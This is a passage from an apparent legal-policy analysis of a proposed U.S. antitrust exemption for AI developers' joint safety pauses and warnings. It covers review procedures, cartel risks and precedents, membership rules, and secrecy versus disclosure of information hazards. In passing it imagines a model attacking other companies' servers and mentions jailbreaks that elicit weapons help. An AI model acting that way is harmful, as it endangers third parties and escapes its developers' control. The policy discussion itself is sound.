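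The most obvious adviser is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests AI models and works with developers under voluntary agreements. For each proposed pause, it could assess whether the test results support the claimed danger, whether the pause would reduce that danger, and what result would show that work could safely resume. The Attorney General would then decide whether the restriction was broader than necessary. The pandemic exemption divides the work in a similar way: the health department organizes the cooperation, and the Attorney General judges its effect on competition.

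The center's opinion should probably carry weight without being binding. If the center could veto a pause, antitrust officials would have less reason to examine the case themselves, but if officials could ignore its opinion, companies would again have lawyers judging questions of biology. Congress could require the Attorney General to give written reasons for departing from the center's advice.

The center has its own conflicts of interest. It depends on developers for access to their models, so it has a reason to keep them happy, as the Agriculture Department did with farmers. It also belongs to a department that promotes American business. It would need outside help on some risks, such as health officials' advice on pathogens. The statute would have to let the Justice Department share the companies' notice with all of these advisers, which the Schiff-Banks bill doesn't clearly do.

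Congress could instead put the Commerce Department in charge and require the Justice Department's consent, as it did for exporters. The department with the technical experts would then also make the final decision. But export certificates rarely involve much conflict between trade and competition, while AI pauses always would. The Attorney General seems the better choice to make the final decision because the review is mainly meant to protect customers.

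### Deadlines and emergencies

A deadline means little unless the law specifies what happens when an official misses it. The 1982 export act and the pandemic exemption both set deadlines without specifying this. Australia treats silence as consent. This gives companies certainty and pressures officials, but a busy or sympathetic agency could approve a harmful pause by doing nothing. If silence meant refusal, the agency could block a useful pause just as easily.

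For AI, Congress could extend protection briefly if the Attorney General didn't answer a notice. A notice could give developers six weeks of temporary protection from the day they filed it. The Attorney General would have 15 business days to decide, with a possible extension of 10, as under the pandemic exemption. The full 25 business days would take five weeks, leaving developers a week to wind down the pause if the Attorney General refused. If no answer came, they would get another six weeks and could then ask a court to order a decision. A year-long pause would always need explicit approval.

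The bill requires notice before any delay, which could be awkward in an emergency. A developer can write to the Antitrust Division in an hour, but it may not be able to describe the "specific" risk in detail while its engineers are still working out why a model is attacking other companies' servers. The law could let developers act after sending a two-sentence message and file the full notice within 72 hours. Their protection should end if they miss the 72-hour deadline, because developers might otherwise call every pause an emergency to avoid filing the full notice.

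Even this exception should be narrow, because each developer can shut down its own model without asking anyone. Companies need emergency protection for an agreement only when one of them won't stop unless the others do, or when stopping separately would be too slow.

### Political favoritism and agency capacity

The more power officials have over a pause, the more valuable their goodwill becomes. An administration could quickly approve an agreement among friendly companies and delay a critic's application. It could also ask for something unrelated in return for approval, such as cheaper models for federal agencies. The White House has interfered in antitrust enforcement before. In 1971 President Nixon ordered the Justice Department to drop an appeal against the conglomerate ITT, although he soon backed down.

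AI companies have particular reasons to worry. According to Just Security, the executive branch put export controls on two of Anthropic's models for 18 days because of concerns about their capabilities, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Officials may have had good security reasons in both cases, but they already have considerable power over when companies can sell their models. President Trump has also publicly attacked one of the companies that would apply.

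Notice alone doesn't prevent selective enforcement. Under the Schiff-Banks bill, the Attorney General can sue over one company's pause and ignore another's without explaining either choice, and the public wouldn't see the notices. An approval system can at least require written reasons that a judge can review. The 1982 export act lets anyone harmed by a decision challenge it in court within 30 days, so competitors can sue as well as rejected applicants. An AI statute should copy that rule so that a startup can sue when larger rivals win approval for a pause that hurts it.

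Capacity is easier to fix, though only if Congress funds it. The exporters' program manages with a tiny staff because its cases are mostly routine. Reviewing a single AI pause could require people who understand model evaluations, cyberattacks and the subscription market, all within three weeks. The companies could cover much of the cost through filing fees. Fees for large mergers can already exceed $2 million, and a frontier developer could afford something similar. Startups could be exempt.

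Without that money, officials would probably approve agreements they lacked time to investigate, and approval would make those agreements harder for anyone else to challenge. Congress would then do better to keep a simple notice requirement and protect only short pauses.

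## Keeping out cartels that claim to act for safety

Officials will miss some bad agreements under any review procedure that Congress is likely to fund, so the statute's conditions have to make it hard for a cartel to qualify. Writing those conditions is harder because the danger a cartel cites may be real. A developer can be afraid of its next model and also be glad that its rivals have agreed to spend less on theirs.

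### The critics' case

Suppose three leading developers each plan to spend $2 billion on a training run, mainly because the other two are doing the same. If all three delay for a year, none loses customers to the others, and each keeps its $2 billion for another year while selling the models it already has. This gives them a financial reason to agree to the delay even if the new models would be perfectly safe.

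A cartel works only if outsiders can't take its customers. Critics therefore expect a safety agreement among large developers to come with rules for other developers. The rules might require tests that cost a few million dollars, which Google could easily afford but many startups couldn't. They might also require a developer to be able to shut down every copy of its model, which would rule out open-weight models.

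The wording of the Schiff-Banks bill gives the critics some support. In the U.S. Senate text, the delay clause protects agreements to limit the training or release "of artificial intelligence", and doesn't restrict this to the companies' own AI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out the computing power on which many smaller developers train their models. If the three agreed to refuse large training runs to any startup that hadn't passed certain safety tests, they would be limiting training, so they could claim the exemption if they gave notice and proved their purpose. Confining the clause to the companies' own models would prevent this, and developers could still stop suspected distillers from using those models.

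The market is already concentrated. Law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that a small oligopoly controls the technologies on which AI applications depend. They favor regulating it in advance because they expect antitrust enforcement after the fact to be less effective. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, has accused the largest companies of wanting "cartel-like policy" (Information Age, *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says*, 2026). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has also questioned their sincerity.

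Dave Karpf sees a conflict of interest at Anthropic. He notes that the company is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a slowdown would come at a convenient time for it. His summary of the argument, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), adds that Dario Amodei is very concerned about the risks but not concerned enough to delay the share sale. Karpf argues that nobody should rely on an industry to restrain itself when restraint and profit conflict, which doesn't require showing that Amodei is lying.

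In an October 2026 article, Daniel Hanley, a legal analyst at the Open Markets Institute, and Arnav Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse. They don't oppose safety talks, however, and offer a way to structure them until Washington has better leadership. Supervised talks could begin under existing law if they stayed on technical subjects. The Justice Department could clear the agenda in a business review letter and send a lawyer to listen. This would suit warnings and joint tests better than agreed delays.

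Smaller developers' more immediate complaint is that the largest companies and the government make decisions without them. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes critics who think Amodei's essay and OpenAI's later call for American-led technical standards were partly meant to entrench the leading companies. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy with the government for keeping its framework for testing AI models private. The antitrust bill could create a similar dispute, because a startup could lose access to a model or to computing power without learning that its suppliers had notified the government of an agreement.

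### The supporters' reply

Tim Schnabel and Dan Crane, writing in Just Security, answer that anything beyond a good-faith effort to reduce the listed risks would still face all the existing penalties. They also think the bill would help small developers. The Frontier Model Forum has no startups, and even SpaceXAI is not a member, so these companies have fewer ways to work with others on security. This is a fair point, but the bill permits sharing without requiring it, so the Forum's six members could continue to warn only one another.

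Another reply is that an AI cartel would collapse. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, writes that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wants no part of one and that technology executives are too competitive by nature. Personality is a weak safeguard, since competitive people have run plenty of cartels. Better evidence is that outsiders catch up quickly. According to figures from Britain's AI Security Institute, cited by Just Security, open-weight models were six to ten months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities in 2025, and four to seven months behind by mid-2026. If three developers held back their models for a year to protect their prices, free models might overtake them.

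A simple price cartel would probably fail, at least while customers can switch to open-weight models. Many of those models come from the Chinese developers whom the bill's supporters want to slow down. An official who reviews a pause should therefore check early whether the agreement makes it harder for outsiders to compete, because a cartel would need such barriers to last.

### How industries have misused safety

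The closest parallel to AI is a smog case from January 1969, in which the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association. The department alleged that since 1953 they had used a joint research program on exhaust fumes to avoid competing over pollution controls. They had agreed to share their patents without royalties, and allegedly also agreed to install new equipment only on a date that suited them all.

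Drivers wouldn't pay much for equipment that mostly cleaned other people's air, so no carmaker had much to gain by inventing it. But if one carmaker had shown that a device worked, regulators could have required all of them to install it. The patent agreement removed what little advantage an inventor might have had. In 1964, the carmakers said they couldn't fit exhaust controls in California before the 1967 models. That June the state approved four devices from independent manufacturers, and the carmakers then found that they could fit their own to the 1966 models.

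The carmakers settled later in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, promising not to restrain competition over pollution controls and to license the patents free of royalties. Farmers whose crops the smog had damaged also sued, but a federal appeals court held in 1973 that they couldn't claim antitrust damages because they neither competed nor bought in the market for pollution controls. The people harmed by a conspiracy against safety may therefore be unable to sue over it. An AI statute that relies on private lawsuits to stop abuse would have the same gap.

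In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for a similar agreement with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the agreement. The three companies had a legitimate reason to meet, since they were developing the technology together, and the Commission objected to only some of their cooperation.

AI developers could make the same kind of bargain by agreeing not to introduce a costly safeguard until all of them were ready. The Schiff-Banks bill covers this danger reasonably well. Such an agreement would fail the purpose test if the companies' motives became known, and the Attorney General could stop it because it increased the risks. But the Attorney General would first have to learn of it, and the companies wouldn't file a notice that described it honestly.

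#### Seals and codes

Safety standards have also kept competitors out. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a gas burner had twice failed to win the American Gas Association's seal of approval. Its manufacturer said the burner was safer and more efficient than approved ones, and that the association's tests weren't objective and were influenced by competitors. The seal was voluntary in theory, but gas companies that belonged to the association refused to supply gas for unapproved burners. The Supreme Court held that the manufacturer had a valid claim if it could prove this. Cloud companies would be doing much the same thing if they refused to let an uncertified startup train its models.

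*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) shows that a few people can misuse a safety organization's authority to harm a competitor. Hydrolevel sold a device that shut off a boiler when its water ran low, and it had just won an important customer from the dominant manufacturer, McDonnell & Miller. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the engineering society's subcommittee on these devices. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a question to the society about devices with a time delay, like Hydrolevel's. The chairman then wrote the answer, which went out on the society's letterhead and implied that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff showed it to customers, and Hydrolevel eventually went out of business.

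The society argued that it had gained nothing and had never approved the plan. The Supreme Court still held it liable, partly because a standards body that can be sued has a reason to watch its own volunteers. Congress should therefore keep some liability in place for any AI standards body it protects.

*Allied Tube*, the case about plastic conduit, shows that open membership can fail to prevent abuse. Anyone who paid could join the fire-safety association and vote. Steel interests recruited 230 new members and spent more than $100,000 on their fees and attendance. The recruits included a sales director's wife, and few had the documents they needed to follow the discussion. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote. With their votes, the association rejected the plastic product by 394 to 390.

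#### A condition that some universities allegedly broke

Congress has also tried attaching a strict condition to an exemption. In 1991 the Justice Department sued the Ivy League universities and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for comparing the financial aid they planned to offer students admitted to several of them. The universities said this let them spend limited funds on the students who needed help most. In 1994 Congress allowed universities to agree on common principles for measuring a family's need, but only if they admitted all their students "on a need-blind basis", without considering whether the family could pay.

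In 2022 former students sued 17 universities that had cooperated under the exemption. They alleged that at least nine weren't need-blind, because they favored the children of wealthy donors or considered ability to pay when admitting applicants from waiting lists. The others allegedly lost the exemption too, by cooperating with universities that didn't qualify. The universities denied this, but a judge let the case proceed. By the end of 2024, twelve had agreed to pay about $320 million in total. The plaintiffs' expert had estimated the students' losses at $685 million before trebling.

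Because the universities settled, no court decided whether those twelve had broken the condition. The case still suggests that a condition based on conduct is easier to enforce than one based on purpose. Plaintiffs could look for evidence of how a university treated donors' children without having to prove why it had joined the group. But the group had been cooperating for more than twenty years when the plaintiffs sued, and nobody in government was responsible for checking admissions. An AI statute could set an equally concrete condition, such as a failed test, and name someone to check it.

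### Collusion in registered research ventures

These cases don't show how often cooperation leads to collusion. Two groups of economists studied this by examining joint research ventures registered under the NCRPA and its 1984 predecessor.

*Collusion through Joint R&D* (Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts, 2014) used changes in members' market shares to test whether research ventures helped them collude. Members whose costs fall through joint research can lower their prices and should gain customers from outsiders, while members who use the venture to collude raise prices and lose customers to outsiders. The study combined the register with company accounts to estimate the changes in market shares. It adjusted for companies choosing whether to join, since a company that is already losing customers might be more likely to look for partners.

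Ventures among companies that didn't compete with one another appeared to make their members more efficient. But members lost market share when they belonged to large networks of direct competitors that met in several ventures at once, which suggests collusion. This is a concern for AI because the same few developers join multiple groups together. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic belong to the Frontier Model Forum and are also planning a standards authority together.

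Goeree and Helland (2010), in *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, used a change in enforcement to test whether research ventures help companies collude. In 1993 the Justice Department made its leniency program more generous, giving the first cartel member to confess a better chance of avoiding prosecution. Cartels became riskier to join because any partner might confess, while joint research remained just as useful. If companies formed ventures only for research, the change shouldn't have affected how often they formed them.

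Goeree and Helland examined ventures formed from 1986 to 2001. They estimated that the change cut the probability of joining a venture by 34 percent for telecommunications companies, 33 percent for computer and semiconductor makers, and 27 percent for oil refiners. Goeree, by then publishing as Michelle Sovinsky, reached the same general conclusion in a 2022 journal article.

Neither study identifies an actual cartel. A company's market share can fall because its research failed, and Duso and colleagues had to rely on an economic model to distinguish this from collusion. Goeree and Helland compared companies' behavior before and after 1993, so other changes in those years could have contributed to their results. For example, the federal grants that Link and colleagues associated with joint research were shrinking by the late 1990s. Both studies also cover only registered ventures, which may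 differ from unregistered ones.

Still, two different methods produced similar findings. The registered ventures also had much weaker protection than the Schiff-Banks bill would give. A drafter should therefore assume that some companies will use a stronger safe harbor to collude, even if most don't.

### The bill's purpose test and internal controls

The bill's main safeguard is the requirement that companies act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. The bill defines this as having "not more than an insubstantial part of the relevant action being for other purposes". Suppose three developers pause for six months to fix a flaw, but the fix takes only four, and the other two months give their sales teams time to prepare. A third of the pause then serves another purpose, so the exemption should not apply.

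Suppose the fix takes all six months, and the pause also saves each developer $1 billion. The definition refers to parts of the action, not parts of the motive, so developers could argue that the savings don't matter. That is probably the better reading, because almost every pause saves money and the opposite reading would leave the delay clause with little to protect. But under that reading, the test doesn't address the critics' main worry, a pause that companies want for both safety and profit.

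The purpose test would work best against agreements like the smog agreement, where company documents might contradict the official explanation. It would be least effective against people who sincerely believe a safety argument that strongly favors their own interests. The engineers in *Professional Engineers* may well have believed that price competition led to unsafe bridges, and they could have passed a test of good faith. The bill also doesn't specify whose purpose counts if a company's safety team supports an agreement out of fear of the risks, while its finance chief just welcomes the reduced competition.

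The bill's other safeguard requires recipients of information to have internal controls. For example, if a developer learns that a rival's unreleased model is dangerously good at chemistry, the warning should go to the developer's safety team and not to the people who decide what to launch next.

Companies already use arrangements of this kind before mergers. A small "clean team", often made up of outside consultants, studies the other company's secrets and passes on only general conclusions. But these controls can't make people forget what they have learned, and a researcher who learns that a rival has solved a hard problem may work differently because they now know it can be solved.

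The requirement also applies only to recipients, so a developer that wanted to coordinate launches could put its schedule in every safety warning without violating it. The purpose test might catch this, but a rule that senders must leave out commercial details the warning doesn't need would be simpler to apply. Controls matter less for a pause, because the companies have to know one another's release plans to agree on it.

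### Requiring the least restrictive means

The purpose test depends on motive, so the bill also needs to limit how restrictive the companies' agreements can be. If a model gives dangerous advice on growing pathogens, its developer might be able to block those questions or limit the model to vetted laboratories. If so, withholding the model from everyone would be hard to justify, however sincere the developers were. The bill doesn't rule out a pause that is longer or broader than necessary. Requiring companies to use the least restrictive means would do so.

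Taken literally, though, the phrase is too strict. With hindsight, a plaintiff's expert can nearly always think of a slightly milder measure, even though the companies would have had to choose within days. Ordinary antitrust law is more lenient, and in *NCAA v. Alston* the Supreme Court said that businesses don't have to use anything like the least restrictive means. "Reasonably necessary", the phrase in the 2006 pandemic exemption, would be safer. The law could also require companies to list in their notice the milder measures they considered and explain why each wouldn't work. A judge would still depend on the companies for most of the technical evidence, so this requirement would be much weaker without an outside expert to check that evidence.

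### Who may join

A safety group that shares valuable warnings only among its members can put everyone else at a disadvantage. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court ruled against a news cooperative whose rules made it hard for members' competitors to join. But in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Court declined to presume that a buying cooperative broke the law by expelling a store, unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something stores needed to compete. A safety group with the only early warnings about dangerous flaws would be closer to the news cooperative.

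The bill has no rule on membership. The obvious remedy would be to require every safety group to admit any developer on fair terms, with fees that rise with revenue. Startups would get the same warnings as Google. They could also notice when participants in a technical discussion began to move toward excluding them, and would have good reason to complain.

But a newspaper that joined the Associated Press received news, which was going to be published anyway. A member of an AI safety group might receive a working jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological weapons. An honest startup with four employees and poor security could leak it, and a company secretly acting for a foreign government could use it. The bill excludes such companies, but the exclusion works only if someone discovers the connection. A French or Canadian model could be vulnerable to the same jailbreak, so excluding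 every foreign company would be a mistake, even though it would be simpler.

Cybersecurity has a useful precedent. Makers of Linux, a free operating system, warn one another about unpublished security flaws through a private mailing list. Its published membership criteria include having users outside one's own organization and a record of fixing flaws promptly. Small organizations can qualify, and size alone does not entitle an applicant to join. Members may normally keep a flaw secret for no more than 14 days.

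An AI group could publish similar criteria, based on security rather than revenue or competitors' approval. It could also tell every developer that a certain type of jailbreak exists, but give the actual prompt only to those that meet the criteria. A neutral tester could run the prompt on the other developers' models and report whether it worked. A startup with a vulnerable model may still need the prompt to fix it, in which case the tester might have to help with the repair.

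Someone other than the members should hear appeals from rejected applicants. Otherwise, a large developer could use security as a pretext for excluding a competitor it dislikes. In light of *Allied Tube*, the group should also limit each company to one vote and leave technical findings to people without a stake in the result.

Opening a pause to every developer can do customers the most harm, because they have nowhere else to go if every developer joins. A pause by three companies leaves customers with alternatives but may achieve little if a fourth releases an equally dangerous model. Congress should at least stop the participants from punishing companies that decline to join, for example by cutting off their computing power. If the danger is so great that nobody should be allowed to decline, the government should order the pause.

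### Who is in the room

Another safeguard is for companies to send only technical staff with no commercial role. People who don't know the launch schedule can't reveal it, and they are less likely to start talking about prices. This works for agreements on tests and warnings but not for pauses, which need an executive's approval. It also wouldn't have prevented the abuse in *Hydrolevel*, because both men had the expertise that a boiler committee needs. Many researchers at AI companies own shares in their employer, so even those with no commercial role may profit from a competitor's delay. Startups would struggle to follow a strict rule, since the person who tests the model may also sell it. They could send an outside expert or have a lawyer attend instead.

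An independent observer can stop an improper conversation or report it. Many trade associations already have an antitrust lawyer attend their meetings, but that lawyer works for the members. A Justice Department observer would be more independent but might be less able to tell a technical discussion of computing power from a discussion of how much each company planned to buy. Pairing a lawyer with a government AI specialist might work better.

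Amodei compares outside evaluators at AI companies to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that banks obey supervisors who can bring serious penalties. An observer who can only write a critical report doesn't have that power. The statute should therefore let the observer suspend a meeting's legal protection on the spot, subject to later review.

Minutes show when companies change their reason for an agreement, for example if three developers say in March that a pause is about biological weapons and in September that it was about cyberattacks. They are also inexpensive to keep, and honest companies may want them as evidence of good faith. But neither minutes nor an observer will reveal what executives say to each other after the meeting. In the 1990s, companies fixing the price of lysine, an additive in animal feed, created a trade association as cover for their meetings and prepared false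 agendas. An executive who was secretly recording for the FBI exposed them.

Enforcers need insiders to expose cartels that claim to act for safety. The Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act of 2020 protects employees who report criminal antitrust violations, but misuse of an AI exemption might not be criminal. Congress could protect people who report such misuse even if it isn't a crime. Researchers who joined a company to work on safety might be especially willing to object if their work became an excuse for higher prices.

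### Losing protection after abuse

Under the bill, a company that fails the purpose test loses the exemption for that conduct but can claim it again for its next agreement. The bill may be stricter with recipients that misuse information, but it doesn't specify how long they lose the exemption or which other agreements the loss covers.

A longer penalty would do more to deter abuse. If a court found that a developer had used a safety agreement to fix prices, Congress could bar that developer from the delay exemption for five years. The ban shouldn't cover urgent warnings, because the public would be less safe if a developer that had once cheated became afraid to report a dangerous flaw.

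The penalty should also fall only on the company responsible. In the financial aid case, universities that said they were need-blind faced claims partly because of what others had allegedly done in private. If companies could lose their protection because of a partner's hidden emails, the careful ones would be the most likely to avoid these agreements. A partner that knew about the abuse and stayed in the agreement could be penalized too.

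Applying every safeguard to every exchange would defeat much of the purpose of a safe harbor. A researcher who finds a jailbreak on a Saturday can't wait for an observer before calling another developer, and a short record of the call is probably enough. Formal groups can manage membership rules, and developers planning a pause have time to apply every safeguard. The table gives possible terms for each safeguard.

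| Safeguard | In the Schiff-Banks bill | Possible terms |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and good faith | Yes | Judge the purpose by what the people who approved the agreement knew and wrote at the time |
| Internal controls | Yes, for recipients | Senders also leave out prices, costs and any launch plans that the warning doesn't need |
| Least restrictive means | No | A pause is no longer or wider than reasonably necessary, and the notice lists milder measures considered |
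| Open membership | No | Written security criteria, fees based on revenue, and appeals to someone outside the group |
| Technical staff | No | No one responsible for prices, sales or launch dates attends technical meetings, with an exception for startups |
| Independent observers | No | A government observer attends meetings about pauses and can suspend their protection |
| Minutes | No | Participants record who attended, what they discussed and what they decided, and keep the record for at least six years |
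| Loss of protection | Only for the conduct that fails, and for recipients that misuse information | A five-year ban from the delay exemption for a company that abuses it |

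## What to publish and what to withhold

Minutes and observers are of little use until somebody suspects an agreement, and customers and competitors are often the first to suspect one. If three suppliers each tell a hospital that their new models will be late, the hospital may blame engineering problems. If it knows that the suppliers agreed on the delay, it can complain to the Justice Department or sue. Publishing the agreement also gives courts a record of its terms.

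But a notice can also create an information hazard, the risk that true information helps someone cause harm. Suppose three developers announce that they are delaying their models because the models can break into a certain brand of insulin pump. An attacker would then learn which pump to study and, more usefully, that the attack is possible.

### What research ventures publish

Companies that want reduced damages under the NCRPA must accept a notice in the Federal Register, the U.S. government's daily journal, that names them and describes their planned work "in general terms". The parties draft the notice and approve the final text, according to the Department of Justice. The rest of their filing stays confidential, though it can be disclosed in a court or agency proceeding that protects it from wider release.

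The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2020) is a typical example. It concerns MLCommons, an association that measures how well AI systems perform, and appeared two weeks after the association filed. It names more than 40 members, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook, NVIDIA and Alibaba. Their planned work includes joint research on "the measurement and validation of machine learning" and any other activities the board may approve. An update from the Department in August 2025 added 23 people and organizations and recorded one departure. A customer could learn from these notices who belonged to the group, but not what the members had promised one another.

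The Department of Justice publishes such notices even for ventures in sensitive fields. In 2018 it published one for a consortium that develops defenses against weapons of mass destruction, naming more than 90 parties and listing subjects such as detecting weapons and neutralizing their ingredients. The consortium was still reporting changes in February 2026, according to the Federal Register (2026). This is only partly reassuring for AI. Defense contractors' work on detecting chemical weapons is already well known, so a notice of a sudden agreement to stop one kind of AI research would reveal more.

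An NCRPA notice would also be too vague and too slow for a coordinated pause. It doesn't have to state how long a restriction will last. The government has 30 days to publish the notice, so a six-week pause could be mostly over before customers heard of it.

### A confidentiality rule borrowed from cybersecurity

When companies send threat information to the federal government under the 2015 cybersecurity sharing act, agencies must withhold it from requesters under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and state public-records laws don't apply to it. Agencies may use the information only for listed purposes, such as stopping an attack, preventing deaths or investigating espionage. Regulators generally can't use it to take action against a company's lawful activities.

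These rules suit threat information. A bank might not report a break-in if its customers could read the report. Those customers lose little by not knowing that the bank warned a competitor, because the two banks still compete.

The Schiff-Banks bill uses much the same wording for a very different document, the notice of a joint delay. Under the U.S. Senate text, the notice counts as "voluntarily shared information", and the Justice Department must withhold from the public, "without discretion", both the notice and anything derived from it that would reveal its substance. Officials therefore couldn't publish the companies' names and the length of the delay, even if doing so seemed harmless. The companies could still announce the agreement themselves.

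The bill reserves the notice for use in the Attorney General's injunction suits. This limit doesn't mention Congress, the FTC or state attorneys general, so their access to the notice depends on how other laws interact with it.

Congress has the best claim to see the notices. FOIA expressly does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress, so the bill's FOIA clause wouldn't stop a committee from asking for them. But a reluctant department could cite the bill's limit on use, since congressional oversight is not an injunction suit. The sponsors could settle this by adding a sentence on disclosure to Congress.

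The FTC would be worse off than it is under the NCRPA, which requires ventures to notify both agencies. Because the FTC has no part in the injunction suits, the Justice Department apparently couldn't forward a notice to it. The FTC could demand documents from the companies, but it would first have to suspect something.

State attorneys general would have a similar problem. The Clayton Act requires the Justice Department to share relevant investigative files with a state attorney general who asks for them, but only "to the extent permitted by law." The bill's limit on use would probably prevent the department from sharing a notice with them.

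Private plaintiffs couldn't get the notice under FOIA, and probably couldn't get it from the department during a lawsuit. In *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), the Supreme Court held that similar limits on the use of census information also protected that information from discovery. The companies' own copies might be easier to get. In *St. Regis Paper v. United States* (1961), the Court let the FTC demand a company's copies of its census reports because the confidentiality law then restricted only the government. Congress soon changed that law to protect the copies, and developers might ask for the same protection.

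A plaintiff would still need to know enough about the agreement to file a complaint that survived *Twombly*. Federal law normally gives customers four years to bring an antitrust claim for damages. Courts can extend that time if the defendants hid a conspiracy, but developers could answer that Congress had made the notice confidential. Unless someone announced or leaked the agreement, customers might learn of it only if the Attorney General sued.

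### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

Some facts about AI are dangerous enough to justify secrecy, at least for a while. On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of classified government systems to speed up their move to newer encryption. It said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some of the encryption now in use. In a joint statement three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it about what to disclose.

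The companies did not name the affected algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

Outsiders began inferring what the NSA had withheld almost at once. In its advisory, the NSA told operators which algorithms to look for but didn't say that any were broken. According to *Prince* (Constantin, 2026), the list included most elliptic curves, a common basis for encryption, but not two of the larger ones. Within a day, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had concluded that the widely used 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. The NSA has not confirmed this.

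The vagueness also caused problems. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that RSA, another common type of encryption, was also affected, while Valsorda thought RSA looked fine for the time being. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged and that an official felt the need to say that people "don't need to hoard food". In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) worried that organizations without solid information would rush to replace their encryption and cause outages. Experts who knew more were reportedly sworn to secrecy.

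Nobody has shown that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed with each other to limit this research. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration asked developers to pause it and that it is unclear whether all of them did. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA has disputed reports that it requested a pause. But two developers who were asked to pause might well want an agreement, since neither would like to stop while the other kept going.

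If they had agreed in August not to use their models for code-breaking research for six months, a public notice mentioning elliptic curves would have shown attackers where to look. Even a mention of cryptography alone would have encouraged every foreign code-breaking agency to try the same research with its own models. A safer notice would have disclosed only that two named companies had agreed to limit certain research uses of unreleased models until February. Customers would have learned that an agreement existed and when it would end, and attackers would have learned much less than they did from the NSA's list.

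An antitrust notice is easier to write safely than a security warning because it doesn't have to specify what needs fixing. The NSA had to give operators some idea of which systems to change, and Valsorda worked backward from its instructions. But a precise description of a restriction can reveal the same information. If the developers had agreed that their models would refuse questions about 256-bit curves, an accurate summary would have revealed the suspected weakness.

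### Releasing information in layers

A statute could specify who receives which information and when, instead of requiring full publication or full secrecy. The periods in the table are suggestions.

| When | Who receives it | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Before the restriction starts | The Justice Department, the FTC and cleared technical advisers | The agreement, the affected models, the test results and the reason for the restriction |
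| Within two business days of the start | Everyone | The parties, the kind of restriction and its start and end dates |
| After one year, or earlier if the companies fix the weakness | Everyone | The risk, the affected models, how long the restriction lasted and what it achieved |
| Every year | Congress | Totals for all agreements |

The public notice should use standard descriptions, such as "delaying a release", "stopping training" or "limiting certain uses", so that companies don't reveal a weakness by describing the restriction too precisely. It should leave out which of the bill's six risks is involved. Customers would then find it harder to judge the companies' reasons, but they could still see whether a promised two-month delay has become a six-month one. The companies could draft the notice, as they do under the NCRPA, but the Justice Department should be able to correct it without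 their approval.

The confidential filing should have a commercial part and a technical part. An economist at the FTC needs to know which products are late and how many customers are waiting, but doesn't need the prompt that gets a model to design a toxin. State attorneys general could receive the commercial part if they kept it confidential and the statute overrode state public-records laws. Only officials and advisers with security clearances would see the technical part.

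Judges need access to both the published and the withheld material. A developer's best evidence of its purpose may be a test result that reveals a weakness and should not be published. The statute could let a judge read that evidence in private and let a cleared expert examine it for the plaintiffs. Otherwise the developer might have to choose between disclosing the weakness and losing the exemption.

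#### When the reasons come out

The right time to publish the technical reasons depends on the danger. In July 2026, Anthropic published details of attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). By contrast, the cryptography at issue in December will take time to replace. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, and many other organizations will probably take longer.

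After the first year, the Attorney General could keep the technical part secret for another six months at a time, giving Congress written reasons for each extension. The commercial part should be published after a year regardless, leaving customers roughly three years to sue. Some technical details should never be published. A method for making a pathogen more contagious is still dangerous after developers have filtered it out of their own models. The later account could state that the models had given dangerous biological help and that the developers had blocked it, without naming the pathogen.

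The NSA should advise on these extensions but not decide them. It breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it may want to exploit a weakness. Soghoian makes a similar argument about flaws the government itself finds. He thinks the existing process for deciding whether to disclose them favors secrecy, and it probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

The annual report has a precedent in the 1993 extension of the NCRPA, which required the Attorney General to send both judiciary committees a list of notified ventures, with their purposes and members, and any federal antitrust cases about them (U.S. Code, 2011). An AI report could give the number of agreements of each kind, their planned and actual lengths, and how often the Attorney General extended secrecy. Committee members with a reason to look further could inspect individual filings.

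Individual warnings about jailbreaks shouldn't need public notices. A standing group could instead publish its membership and the number of warnings it handled each year.

### A sample notice

A public notice of a joint delay could read as follows. The companies are invented.

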